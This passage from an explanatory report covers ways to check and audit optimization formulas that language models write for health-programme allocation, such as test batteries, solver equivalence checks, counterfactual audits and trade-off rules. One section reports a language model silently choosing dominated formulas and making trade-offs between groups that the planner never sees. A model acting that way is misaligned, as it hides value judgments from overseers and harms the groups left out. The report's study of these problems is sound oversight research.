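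*ReLoop*, a system by Lian and colleagues, uses a rougher version of the idea. It shrinks a limit to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the result changes by less than 5%, assuming that a limit with no effect must be missing from the code. But if a phone contract allows a million minutes a month and the programme uses 500, cutting the limit to 1,000 changes nothing, so the rule flags a correct model. Li and Hai prove that no threshold avoids this problem, except one so lax that it never flags anything.

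They tried their own version of the threshold rule and the battery on 326 correct models, then on 6,947 copies that each had one planted error. The table gives the share of models that each method flagged. The middle column shows the battery's results when it had no trusted description of the problem beyond the roles of the numbers.

| Planted error | Battery, with a trusted description | Battery, without one | Threshold rule |
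|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled (harmless) | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
| No error | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

With a trusted description, the battery caught 56.1% of errors across the five types that Li and Hai treat as core. The threshold rule catches a larger share of most error types, but it also flags more than half of the correct models, so a reviewer has little reason to believe any particular flag. The battery also caught 40.4% of the faulty models that happened to reach the right optimal value, all of which a comparison with an answer key would miss. A full check takes about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds.

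The middle column is closer to ordinary use. Without a trusted description, detection across all the planted errors fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and the battery never caught a constraint that the language model had left out. The battery had to take its list of constraints from the model under test, so any rule missing there was also missing from the tests. A planner's written record can supply some of the missing rules, because it lists them independently of the formula.

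The zero in the bottom row also depends on each number's role being labelled correctly. When a language model read the roles from the problem text, the battery flagged 155 of 562 models that had reached the correct answer. Li and Hai checked all 155 and found real faults in 23%. The other 77% were flagged because of misread roles, such as a per-unit rate treated as a limit. Skipping the tests where a number's supposed role conflicted with its place in the model reduced the false alarms to 13, but also cut the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%. In a small health allocation problem, a person could label the roles by hand in a few minutes.

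**Proven blind spots.** Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind can miss some changes to the formula. They can't detect a rescaling of the whole objective, which is harmless, or an extra constraint that never affects the result in any tested situation, which may matter later. The most worrying case is a consistent unit error in one coefficient, such as a travel time to one clinic given in minutes when the model expects hours. Changing that number still moves the result in the right direction, with the right pattern of diminishing returns, but on a stretched scale, so no test that changes this number alone is sure to detect the error. The exchange test can detect it if another clinic has the same role and the correct unit, because swapping the two clinics' numbers then changes the result. Nearly all the detections in the "ten times too large" row came from this test.

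### Adapting the tests to a reward function

The battery covers linear and integer programs, in which an optimizer chooses quantities within explicit limits. Li and Hai don't apply it to the reward function of a restless bandit, so the versions below are adaptations, and their detection rates are unknown.

| Original test | Version for the calling programme | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
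| Direction, for a resource | Raise the budget from 100 calls to 110. The total reward must not fall. | The scheduler or simulation is broken. |
| Crushing | With 10 calls guaranteed to low-income women, cut the budget to 5. The optimizer must report that no valid list exists. | The guarantee never reached the optimizer. |
| Direction, for a weight | Raise the weight on older women. Their total engagement must not fall. | The sign is reversed, or the bonus goes to another group. |
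| Pricing out | Raise the weight on older women to 1,000. In the invented programme, all 100 calls must go to them. | The bonus doesn't depend on listening, as in R = s + 3 × older. |
| Exchange | Compare two women who differ only in a trait the planner didn't mention, such as language. Their points must be equal. | The language model invented a preference. |

The budget test is the easiest to carry over but the least useful here, because a formula that favours entirely the wrong women would pass it. The exchange test looks more promising. In the experiments by Behari and colleagues, it would have caught the unintended bonus for Gujarati speakers, which couldn't be seen in the outcome summary.

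The direction test for a weight has a short proof. Suppose the optimizer picks list P at the old weight and list Q at a higher one. Then P scores at least as high as Q at the old weight, and Q scores at least as high as P at the new one. The only change is the extra credit for engaging older women, so Q must engage at least as many of them as P. The proof assumes an exact optimizer, but the Whittle index is approximate and simulations are noisy, so a small drop warrants a repeat run before anyone blames the formula.

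Even under a correct formula, a group may still get calls after its weight is set to zero, so checking that the calls disappear is not a reliable test. Li and Hai prove that the equivalent test is invalid for maximization problems in general, since an activity that earns nothing can still help to meet a requirement. For example, a woman whose engagement earns no points might still get a call because she fills a guaranteed place.

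The tests in the table also miss unit errors. If the planner wants a 25% bonus for older women and the formula has 25 instead of 0.25, the formula still passes every test. If the record gives low-income women the same bonus, exchanging the two traits exposes the error. Otherwise, only the size check in the term-by-term reading will catch it.

### Comparing two models with a logic solver

When there are two versions of a model, such as the mathematics and the code, or two independent translations, a logic solver can sometimes prove whether they describe the same problem. A logic solver either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist. *ORSMT*, the October 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, uses one to look for a plan that one model allows and the other forbids. It then looks for a pair of plans, x and y, that the models rank differently:

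(x ≻_A y and y ≽_B x) or (x ≻_B y and y ≽_A x)

Here x ≻_A y means that model A rates x strictly better than y, and y ≽_B x means that model B rates y at least as good as x. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, and both models allow the same plans, the models will agree on which plans are best. If it finds a pair, the reviewer has a concrete example of the disagreement.

Such an example can distinguish the two readings of "low-income and older." Suppose x engages one woman who is older but not poor, and y engages one woman who is neither older nor poor. The formula that adds a point per trait scores them 2 and 1, while the formula that gives extra points only for women with both traits scores them 1 and 1. A planner who can't read either formula can still say whether x is better than y.

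A reviewer can compare two one-line reward functions without a logic solver by listing, in a column for each formula, the points each type of woman earns when engaged minus the points she earns when not engaged. If one column is a constant multiple of the other, the formulas rank women identically whatever the gains, as long as the women's traits stay fixed during the run. For women with neither trait, low income only, older age only and both, the column 1, 2, 2, 3 is equivalent to 10, 20, 20, 30 but not to 1, 1, 1, 5.

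For full optimization models, the solver finds differences that other checks miss. In one industrial problem about building boats, planes, trains and trucks, the mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan was to build 89 trains and nothing else, so both versions returned the correct value of 623, and *ReLoop* passed the program with full confidence. Across all the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested, *ReLoop* flagged 9.5% of those that didn't match and 0.4% of those that did. These figures come from its execution check, so they don't contradict the 54.9% false-alarm rate that Li and Hai measured for its threshold rule.

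*ORSMT* returned a definite answer for 94.6% of 3,034 problems within ten seconds each, but for only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. It handles only linear models and needs a correct match between the variables in the two models being compared. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) used a similar method on 150 pairs of nonlinear models and classified 149 correctly. The one mistake occurred because the language model did not fully match the variables.

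Zhang and colleagues warn that mathematics and code can match perfectly while both omit a requirement. In one case, a company wants to buy tour packages as cheaply as possible, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. The language model left the quality standards out of both the mathematics and the code. It also left one capacity limit out of the mathematics only, and *ORSMT* found and repaired that mismatch. Both versions then gave the same best plan, which was to buy nothing at a cost of zero. With the quality standards restored, the cheapest plan cost 16,300.

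This explains why Zhang and colleagues' automatic repair of the models raised the match rate much more than accuracy. For the smallest language model they tested, 93.4% of outputs had matching mathematics and code after repair, but only about 23% of its final answers were correct. They also tried comparing models directly with requirements taken from the problem text. Of 654 pairs, the solver fully certified 293 and left 232 undecided.

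A tool that reports a formula as "verified" may therefore have verified very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from general software. A proof checker accepted 99.1% of the programs that a language model wrote for one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be. For these, the checker had proved other properties, such as that the program would finish. In a second system, every accepted program referred to a formal specification, but 11% to 15% still failed hidden tests. Anyone buying such a tool for a health programme should ask what it verifies the formula against.

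### Language models as reviewers

A strong language model will catch more errors than the battery, but it will also raise false alarms. Li and Hai tested both on 132 models with planted changes and 60 correct models. DeepSeek-V4-flash, voting five times on each, flagged 93.2% of the changed models and 11.7% of the correct ones. The battery flagged 47.7% of the changed models and none of the correct ones. Together they caught 98.1% of the detectable errors. On a larger set of ordinary outputs, however, DeepSeek-V4-flash rejected 35.6% of the models that had reached the right answer. A sensible approach is to treat the battery's flags as faults once someone has confirmed the roles, and to have a person recheck whatever the language model flags.

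Most automated reviewers check only the finished model. *TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks the intermediate steps. The system first lists the facts in the problem, the ambiguities that could affect the formula and how it has interpreted each one. A language model reviews this list before the system writes any mathematics, and later reviews cover the mathematics and the code. Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

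A health planner should want to see the list of ambiguities, but in *TriVAL* the language model resolves them itself, using the context and the usual conventions of optimization. A planner who never sees the list won't know what assumptions were made, only that another language model approved them. The number of review rounds is also limited, and when they run out, the system moves on to the mathematics even if the reviewer hasn't accepted the list. A programme could use the same design but have the planner resolve the ambiguities.

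*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) turns a formula into small, concrete questions that are easier to review. For each constraint, the solver produces one plan that satisfies it comfortably, one that only just satisfies it and one that breaks it. A language model reads the original problem and decides whether each plan is acceptable. In one example, a formula mistakenly divided a storage limit of 200,000 by 10,000, so it rejected any stock above 20. A reviewer might overlook the division in the code but can easily see that a stock of 21 should be allowed. In other questions, one number in the best plan, such as the total profit, is hidden, and the language model has to work it out from the rest.

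Using these checks to choose among several candidate formulas raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o, and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1. Formulas that passed every check were right 91.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.5% with DeepSeek-R1. However, only 34% of GPT-4o's correct formulas and 23% of DeepSeek-R1's passed every check, so a person would still need to review most correct formulas.

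In a shift-scheduling problem, the formula and the reviewing model's answers reflected the same misreading of "start time", so every answer agreed and the wrong formula passed. In another case, both left out some of the costs when calculating profit. The questions come from the formula, so none of them covers a requirement that the formula leaves out. A health worker could answer the same kind of question ("Is this list acceptable if only nine of the calls go to low-income women?") without repeating the language model's misreading. Someone would still have to add a question for every line of the planner's record, including lines with no counterpart in the formula.

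## Comparing who gets help under different objectives

Reading a formula doesn't show which people it will favour in practice. To find out, someone has to run the optimizer on the same people under several objectives and compare who gets the service. This can be called a counterfactual allocation audit.

The name is not an established term, but the practice has precedents. The closest is *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), in which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight worked out the "counterfactual allocations" of PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. *Auditing What Policies Value* (2023), a project page from CDEP, a development-economics centre at Columbia University, describes the same research as auditing the values implicit in policies.

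PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. It started in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 in 2000, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained from it. They then re-ranked 6,642 households under other priorities, serving the same number each time, and projected the average results.

| What the ranking rewards | School days missed per child per month | Sick days per young child per month | Consumption, compared with the actual ranking |
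|---|---|---|---|
| The actual poverty score | 0.168 | 0.637 | |
| Preferences from a survey of Mexican residents | 0.167 | 0.609 | +0.1% |
| All three outcomes, every household counting equally | 0.164 | 0.655 | +2.3% |
| Gains in schooling only | 0.140 | 0.647 | −0.3% |
| Gains in health only | 0.171 | 0.567 | −0.9% |
| Gains in consumption only | 0.165 | 0.635 | +2.2% |

Rewarding only schooling moved higher-income households up the list, although the formula still gave poorer households more weight. A planner who asked for better school attendance would have no reason to expect this shift from the request's wording or the formula, and would see it only by checking who would be served.

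### Running the audit

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix everything except the objective: the people, their records, the number of calls, the estimates of what a call achieves and, in a simulation, the random seeds.
2. Run the old objective, the new one and each rival reading of the planner's statement.
3. List who enters the allocation and who leaves it.
4. Tabulate calls and outcomes by group, including overlapping groups and groups nobody mentioned.
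5. Raise and lower each weight until the list changes.
6. Replace each proxy with another measure of the same thing.
7. Read the records of the people who moved furthest.

A random seed is the starting number from which a computer generates the chance events in a simulation. Using the same seeds for every objective keeps luck from looking like an effect of the objective. A single seed may happen to favor one objective, so the comparison needs repeating with several. Running the old objective against itself with different seeds also shows how much the results vary by chance. If chance alone changes 8 of the 100 names in a given week, 7 changes under a new objective are not evidence of an effect.

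Ties also need a fixed rule. Under the formula that gives each woman in the invented programme 1 point plus 1 per trait, three of the four groups score exactly 0.30. The tie doesn't matter with 100 calls, because the women whose only trait is being older score 0.40 and receive all of them. With 150 calls, who gets the last 50 would depend on the order of the rows in the spreadsheet.

The rival readings in step 2 come mainly from gaps in the planner's record, such as the two meanings of "and", so it helps to add at least one objective based on a different principle. In *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) reviewed 75 papers, most of them about health care. Some of the objectives they found favour the most vulnerable people, those who would do best afterwards, or those who would gain most. Others minimize the average waiting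 time. Only about a third of the papers considered ethical issues when choosing among such goals. For the calling programme, the first three principles could mean phoning the women least likely to listen unaided, the women most likely to be listening after a call, or the women whose chances of listening a call would raise most. SAHELI does the last of these, and a planner may never have seen who would be called under the other two.

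The audit could replace proxies in the same way, using household income instead of a woman's own earnings, or listening to three messages instead of one. When researchers replaced cost with illness in the American care-management score, the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) provides a framework for exploring a range of defensible targets, and it includes only versions that fit the resource limit. Without that limit, a version could look better only because it serves more people.

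### Reading the lists

The make-up of recipient groups can stay similar while the individual households selected change. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026) notes this in its study of Dibao, China's cash benefit for poor households, which fitted a model of who receives the benefit and simulated the list of recipients. Four alternative versions of the model produced lists that shared between 74.0% and 90.6% of their households with the original. The researchers also refitted each version 30 times with different geographic weights. The typical overlap was then 63% to 73%, but one refit reversed the effect of income, and its list had only 11 households (4.2%) in common with the original. Because group shares can hide households losing the benefit, the audit should also count how many households enter and leave the list.

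The group table can mislead in the other direction when it covers one trait at a time, as the outcome summaries of Behari and colleagues do. Under the formula with 1 point per trait, the invented programme calls the 100 older women who are not poor and none of the 50 older women with low incomes. The row for older women shows that 100 of 150 get a call, which looks like success, and only a row for women with both traits shows that those 50 are left out.

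If the table includes every pair of features, some rows will show large changes by chance. The 43 yes-or-no features in ARMMAN's records form 903 pairs, and hundreds remain even after dropping impossible ones (nobody is in two age bands). The table should therefore include from the start the groups that the planner's record lists as ones that must not lose help. If any other row shows an alarming change, the comparison should be run again with new seeds before anyone acts on it.

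The table should also show results under wider definitions of each group. Verma and colleagues did this for 12 prompts that each asked for two groups, such as older women and women with little education. They first took "older" or "little education" to mean the most extreme bracket in the records. By that definition, the Decision-Language Model raised the two groups' engagement by a combined 6.2%. Combined engagement fell by 0.5% when they counted the two most extreme brackets, and by 8.7% when they counted three. Part of the gain came from lowering engagement among women just outside the favoured bracket, whom many planners would have counted as members of the group.

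A comparison should show both who gets calls and what outcomes follow, because neither can be inferred from the other. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households higher than others, but it also raised their consumption so much more that, according to Björkegren and colleagues, the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7% less weight than other households. Someone who saw only the list of recipients would have concluded that the programme gave indigenous households more weight.

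The choice of baseline can also reverse a finding. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) points out that an allocation may favour one group when compared with doing nothing, and a different group when compared with giving everyone the best available service. In the invented programme with equal weights, women with neither trait get all 100 calls, which raises their average chance of listening by 0.06, while women with both traits gain nothing. If everyone got a call, the averages would rise by 0.30 and 0.10 respectively, so women with neither trait are 0.24 short of their best result and women with both traits are only 0.10 short. An audit report therefore has to state its baseline. The objective currently in use is usually the most informative baseline, because it shows what would change for people already in the programme.

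The last step is to look at individuals. A woman who falls from 850th to 990th place is unaffected when there are 100 calls, so the reviewer should start with the women who gained or lost a call, sorted by how far they moved in the ranking. Ten from each group is a reasonable first sample. For each woman, the reviewer should be able to point to the line in the planner's record that explains the move. If the only explanation is a trait the planner never mentioned, the formula probably contains an unstated assumption.

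### Changing one weight at a time

Suppose the planner of the invented programme has settled on 1 extra point for older age but is unsure about the bonus for low income. If that bonus is b, the formula is R = s × (1 + b × low-income + older). The table shows each group's score for several values of b.

| Bonus b | Both traits | Low-income only | Older only | Neither | Who gets the 100 calls | Extra women engaged |
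|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | Older only | 20 |
| 1.6 | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.300 | Older only | 20 |
| 1.7 | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.300 | Low-income only | 15 |
| 3.0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 | Low-income only | 15 |

Between 1.6 and 1.7, every call moves. The crossing point is where the two groups' scores are equal:

0.15 × (1 + b) = 0.20 × 2, so b = 0.40/0.15 − 1 ≈ 1.67

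At that value, the two lists tie at 40 points under the formula. They have no women in common, and one engages 15 extra women while the other engages 20. A planner would care a great deal about which list is chosen, but a language model that happened to write 1.7 instead of 1.6 would have decided it without anyone noticing.

The reviewer can also check how safe the chosen weight is. The bonus of 1 is below the threshold of 1.67, but that threshold depends on the estimated gains and on the other weight. If a call raised a low-income woman's chance of listening by 0.20 instead of 0.15, the threshold would drop to exactly 1. Cutting the bonus for older age from 1 to 0.8 would lower the threshold for b to 1.4. Changing one weight at a time can miss this interaction, so it is better to vary two uncertain weights together.

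Some outcomes are impossible at any value of b. The formula never divides the calls between low-income and older women, except through an arbitrary tie at the threshold. It also never gives a call to women with both traits, because once b is large enough to rank them above the women who are only older, the 350 women who are only low-income already rank above them. If the planner wants either result, changing b won't produce it, and the programme needs a guaranteed number of calls or a separate term for women with both traits.

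The jump is sharp because every woman in a group has the same gain. In real records the gains vary, so calls would move a few at a time. The reviewer can plot how many calls are reassigned as the weight rises. If the curve is flat around the chosen weight, the exact value hardly matters. If it is steep, the planner should see the lists from both ends of the steep stretch before approving a weight.

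### Measuring side effects

Comparing many formulas by reading tables is slow, so it helps to have one number for how much a formula shifts results across a trait the planner didn't mention. One candidate is the earth mover's distance, which treats two distributions as piles of the same amount of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

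Suppose that under the old objective, 30% of engaged weeks come from women with little schooling, 40% from women with some, and 30% from women with a lot. Under the new objective the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. To get from the first to the second, 10 percentage points have to move one step, from the middle group to the bottom, and another 10 have to move two steps, from the top to the bottom:

0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.30

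If all 20 points had come from the middle group, the distance would be only 0.20. Measuring only the share that moved would give 0.20 in both cases.

Verma and colleagues used this distance in *Balancing Act* (first posted in 2024, published in 2025). They ran each of 18 prompts on 15 simulated versions of ARMMAN's programme. Six prompts named one group to prioritize, and twelve named two. For each trait (age, income or education) that a prompt left out, they measured the distance between the distribution of engagement under the programme's default objective and the distribution under the new formula.

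They compared two ways of avoiding side effects. One was to add a sentence to the prompt asking the language model to keep such shifts small. The other was to let the model write 20 candidate formulas, run each in simulation, and have an ordinary program choose among them. That program scored each formula on how well it served the prioritized groups and on how little it shifted the unmentioned traits, then picked the highest total. (Adding the scores is only one possible rule, and another could pick a different formula.)

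| Who chooses the formula | Treatment of side effects | Change in engagement for prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Request in the prompt | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Separate program | None | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Separate program | Included in the score | +15.4% | 0.099 |

The request in the prompt did more harm than good, because the reduction in the shift from 0.302 to 0.276 is small enough to be chance and the gain for the prioritized groups disappeared. Scoring the side effects outside the model cut the shift by about two-thirds. Moving the choice to a separate program was not enough by itself, and the shift stayed at 0.316 until the score included the side effects. The same pattern appeared in fully synthetic data, where the shift was about 1.15 to 1.22 for the first three methods and 0.24 for the last.

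The result somewhat overstates the winning method's advantage, because the program selected formulas by the same distance that the experiment reported. The comparison on prioritized groups is fairer, since Verma and colleagues judged those groups by a measure the program had not used. Total engagement fell by 6.2% when the language model chose with no instruction about side effects, and by 3.9% when the separate program scored prioritized groups, unintended shifts and total engagement together. The prioritized groups still gained 11.5% in the second version.

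A formula with a low distance can still do harm. In the third version of the invented programme, 50 calls go to women who are both low-income and older, and 50 go to women who are neither. If the calls went instead to 50 women who are only low-income and 50 who are only older, half would still go to low-income women and half to older women. The distance would be zero for both traits, even though every name on the list had changed. The measure also ignores direction, so a shift towards women with little schooling counts the same as a shift away from them, though a planner who wants to help poor women might welcome the first. And when the distance is calculated from shares, as in the schooling example, it shows no change if everybody loses the same percentage. The distance is useful for sorting candidate formulas, but the reviewer still needs the list of who was added and who was dropped.

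### When the estimates are wrong

Every outcome figure in an audit depends on estimates of the service's effect, and these are often poor. ARMMAN had made too few calls to measure their effects reliably, so Verma and colleagues simulated them. They used real data on the women's traits and on how they listened without a call, but generated the effect of a call from a formula based on age, income and education. In one of their three versions, age counted ten times as much as education, and in another the reverse was true. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but ARMMAN can't use it to find out which women would lose calls under a new objective.

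Estimates from real data can be wrong for one group in particular. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) warns that if a model misjudges a racial group's chances of a good outcome, the comparison of policies will unfairly favour or penalize that group. The paper therefore checks calibration separately for each group. If the model is well calibrated, then among people with a predicted 30% chance of a good outcome, about 30% in every group will have one.

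A subtler error is to rank people by their estimated gains and then use the same estimates to predict the results. The people at the top are there partly because chance inflated their estimates. PROGRESA reduced missed school by an average of only 0.005 days per child, yet the schooling-only ranking is predicted to give 0.028 fewer missed days than the actual ranking, and some of that difference is probably noise. One remedy is to estimate gains from half of the records, use them to choose the list, and predict its results using estimates from the other half.

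These problems are worse in small groups. Suppose the invented programme phoned 25 of its 50 women with both traits to measure the effect of a call, and 30% of those phoned then listened, compared with 20% of the rest. The estimated gain is 0.10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.34. Under the formula with 1 point per trait, these women would move to the front of the queue if their gain were above 0.133. The interval includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the audit should report the group's result as unknown instead of printing "no calls" as a firm prediction.

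An audit also cannot tabulate a trait that nobody recorded. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policymaker, whose bias can look like a preference about income if the analysis leaves out race. In a calling programme, the missing trait might be a disability or a husband who controls the phone. Health workers may know about these traits, which is a good reason to have them read the records of the women whose priority changed most between objectives.

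Finally, people may behave differently once the new objective is in use. Calls that worked for women who own a phone may go unanswered when the programme switches to women who share one. Where the service is valuable, as with cash, some applicants will learn which answers on the form raise their priority. No comparison based on old records can predict these changes, so the audit has to be repeated on new records after launch.

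### Using trial data to judge another list

Randomized trials can replace invented effects with measured ones. In a trial of an allocation rule, researchers divide people at random into two groups, apply the rule in one and give nobody the service in the other. Most people get no service whichever group they are in, but the obvious analysis still includes them, because it compares everyone in the first group with everyone in the second.

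Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 women, and 100 women in the first group each get a call. If each call adds an average of 0.8 weeks of listening, the calls add 80 weeks in all. But if the other 900 women in the first group happen to listen for an average of 0.1 weeks less than their counterparts in the second, the first group loses 90 weeks, and the calls will appear to have reduced listening.

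Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, avoid this noise by applying the rule's ranking to both groups. They compare the women it selected in the first group with the women it would have selected in the second:

Effect per call = (total outcome of the k women called − total outcome of the k women the rule would have called in the comparison group) / k

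In simulations, the resulting confidence intervals were between a third and two-fifths as wide as those from the usual method. To match that precision, the usual method sometimes needed ten times as many people.

The same calculation can evaluate a list that the trial never used, as an audit requires, provided that everyone the new rule would have picked in the first group received the service. If researchers gave the service to that whole group, they can try any ranking and any budget afterwards, but if they gave it only to people chosen by the old rule, they can study only lists drawn from those people. For example, a trial of the invented programme under equal weights would have phoned only women with neither trait, so it would give a planner who wants to prioritize low-income or older women no evidence about calls to them.

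Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed an earlier ARMMAN trial of two restless-bandit schedulers. Each group had 3,000 women, and health workers phoned 1,800 of them over six weeks. Over ten weeks of listening records, the average effect across all 1,800 calls was too uncertain to establish a clear benefit from either scheduler. Because 60% of the women got a call, many calls went to women low in the ranking. When the researchers looked only at women phoned in the first one to five weeks, the newer scheduler's calls had a clear positive effect. The five periods overlap, so their results are not independent, and the paper's mathematical guarantees strictly cover only the first week. An audit can still use these results, which suggest that the calls near the top of the list did the most good, and that moving those calls to other women would lose more benefit than moving the ones at the bottom.

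*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) presents a different technique, which gets more precise estimates from trials that compared two rules directly. It identifies people who could have been swapped between groups without changing anyone's treatment. If neither rule would ever have phoned either of two women, for example, it made no difference which group each was in, and their results can be averaged. Averaging across every such set of people removes much of the chance variation. In SAHELI's seven-week trial with about 23,000 women, the method raised the estimated number of engagement drops that the restless bandit prevented from 622 to 815. These figures are falls in listening added up over the weeks, not a count of women who left the programme. The true number is unknown, but in simulations, one trial analysed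 this way was as precise as 2 to 13 trials analysed the usual way.

The standard alternative, inverse propensity weighting, gives some participants more weight so that the sample resembles the people another rule would have served. It works well only when the rules often agree. In a simulation with tuberculosis patients and a single round of decisions, the two rules agreed mainly on the few highest-priority patients. As a result, the variance of inverse propensity weighting was about a tenth of the swapping method's when 3% of patients got help, but four times the swapping method's when 25% did. Mate and colleagues also show that weighting fails when a programme decides again every week, because calculating a woman's chance of a later call would require knowing how all the other women would have responded to calls they never got.

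*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes a method similar to the audit. It uses data from past randomized experiments to compare a fixed set of candidate policies before anyone launches them. The method doesn't yet include budget limits, so it would need further work to compare lists of exactly 100 calls.

Programmes without a suitable trial can start collecting the data. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, design rules that mostly serve the people in greatest need but choose some recipients at random, so that the programme also learns what its service achieves. Tests on data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed that good design can greatly reduce the conflict between serving need and learning. In the invented programme with equal weights, choosing 10 of the 100 weekly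 calls by lottery would reduce the number of extra engaged women by about 0.7, from 30. But over twelve weeks, a plain lottery would send only about 6 of its 120 calls to women with both traits, so the draw would have to give small groups better odds.

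## Choosing a trade-off when priorities conflict

An audit shows who gains and who loses under each formula, but someone still has to choose one. When a planner names two groups, checking can't identify the correct formula because the request doesn't specify how much one group should give up for the other. Kim and colleagues describe public-health objectives as often ambiguous or subjective. A planner can resolve the ambiguity by explaining what "and" means, but how to balance the groups is still a value judgment.

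This example uses the invented programme's 100 calls and excludes the 50 women with both traits. If every call goes to women who are only low-income, 15 more of them listen. If every call goes to women who are only older, 20 more of them listen. An even split adds 7.5 low-income listeners and 10 older ones. None of these three options is better than another for both groups. They lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where one priority can gain only if another loses.

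Arithmetic can rule out some lists. Giving 40 calls to each group and 20 to women with neither trait engages 6 low-income and 8 older women, fewer of each than the even split. The even split dominates this list, which means that it is at least as good on every priority and better on at least one. Choosing among the lists that remain is a policy decision. Dominance also depends on which priorities the planner counts. The 40-40-20 list engages 20 women in all and the even split only 17.5, so a planner who also cares about the total could reasonably prefer the 40-40-20 list.

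### What happens when the language model chooses

In the Decision-Language Model, the language model makes this policy decision when it reads the outcome summaries and chooses a formula. Verma and colleagues plotted each candidate formula's effect on the two groups in a prompt and marked the one the model chose. For "Prioritize agents with old age and agents with low education", the choice was on the frontier but clearly favoured one group. For older age and low income, the model chose a dominated formula, although the pool already held formulas that served the two groups better. Verma and colleagues saw dominated choices in many other runs, and some of these choices harmed one group while strongly helping the other.

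On average, asking for two groups to get priority also left one of them worse off than not asking. Across the 12 two-group prompts, the two groups gained a combined 6.2%, but the worse-served of the two lost 5.3% compared with the default objective. The model's choices didn't make up for this with higher total engagement, which fell by 6.2% across all 18 prompts, compared with 5.4% when a separate program chose on the priorities alone.

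The planner sees only the chosen formula and has no reason to suspect that the pool contained a better one, or that the model has made a trade-off between two groups.

Another model might choose a different trade-off. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks, which stood in for job opportunities, to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Giving the tasks to the most able recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out was more equal. On the study's equality scale, 1 means every recipient gets the same number of tasks, and values near 0 mean one recipient gets nearly all of them. The language models' scores ranged from 0.415 for GPT-5 to 0.637 for Kimi K2, while random assignment scored 0.817.

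Shi and colleagues may be too generous in concluding that most models lean strongly utilitarian, meaning they favour total output over equality. A simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients scored 122 on efficiency, while the best language model scored 69, so the models gave up equality without getting close to the available output. On the study's combined score, equality multiplied by efficiency, only 5 of the 20 models beat random assignment.

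The leanings were also easy to shift. Limiting the length of the models' answers made them favour efficiency more, and adding threats or temptations to the prompt made them favour equality more. These are 2025 models allocating work to other software, so they may not lean the same way in health decisions. The instability is more worrying, because a programme could change its policy by switching models or asking for shorter answers. A more capable model wouldn't remove the problem, because no single definition of fairness can always be satisfied, as Han and colleagues point out.

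### The Social Choice Language Model

Verma and colleagues built the Social Choice Language Model to make the trade-off explicit. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes four candidate formulas in each of five rounds, and all 20 go into a pool.
2. Each candidate gets a separate score for each priority in the planner's sentence.
3. A rule that the user has selected combines the scores, and the candidate with the highest result wins.

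The name comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the conflicting preferences of voters. Here each priority acts as a voter and each formula as a candidate. The experiments used three rules:

- The utilitarian rule picks the formula with the highest sum of scores.
- The Nash rule picks the formula with the highest product.
- The egalitarian rule picks the formula whose lowest score is highest.

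All three belong to one family, the generalized p-mean. For ℓ priorities with scores s₁ to s_ℓ, it is

f_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_ℓ^p) / ℓ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the average score, which ranks formulas in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which ranks formulas in the same order as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Lowering p therefore gives more influence to whichever priority scores lowest.

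Suppose the scores are percentage increases in engagement, first for low-income women and then for older women.

| Candidate | Scores | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 2 | 22 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 14, 6 | 20 | 84 | 6 |
| C | 9, 8 | 17 | 72 | 8 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, the Nash rule picks B and the egalitarian rule picks C. No candidate dominates another, so a planner could defend any of them.

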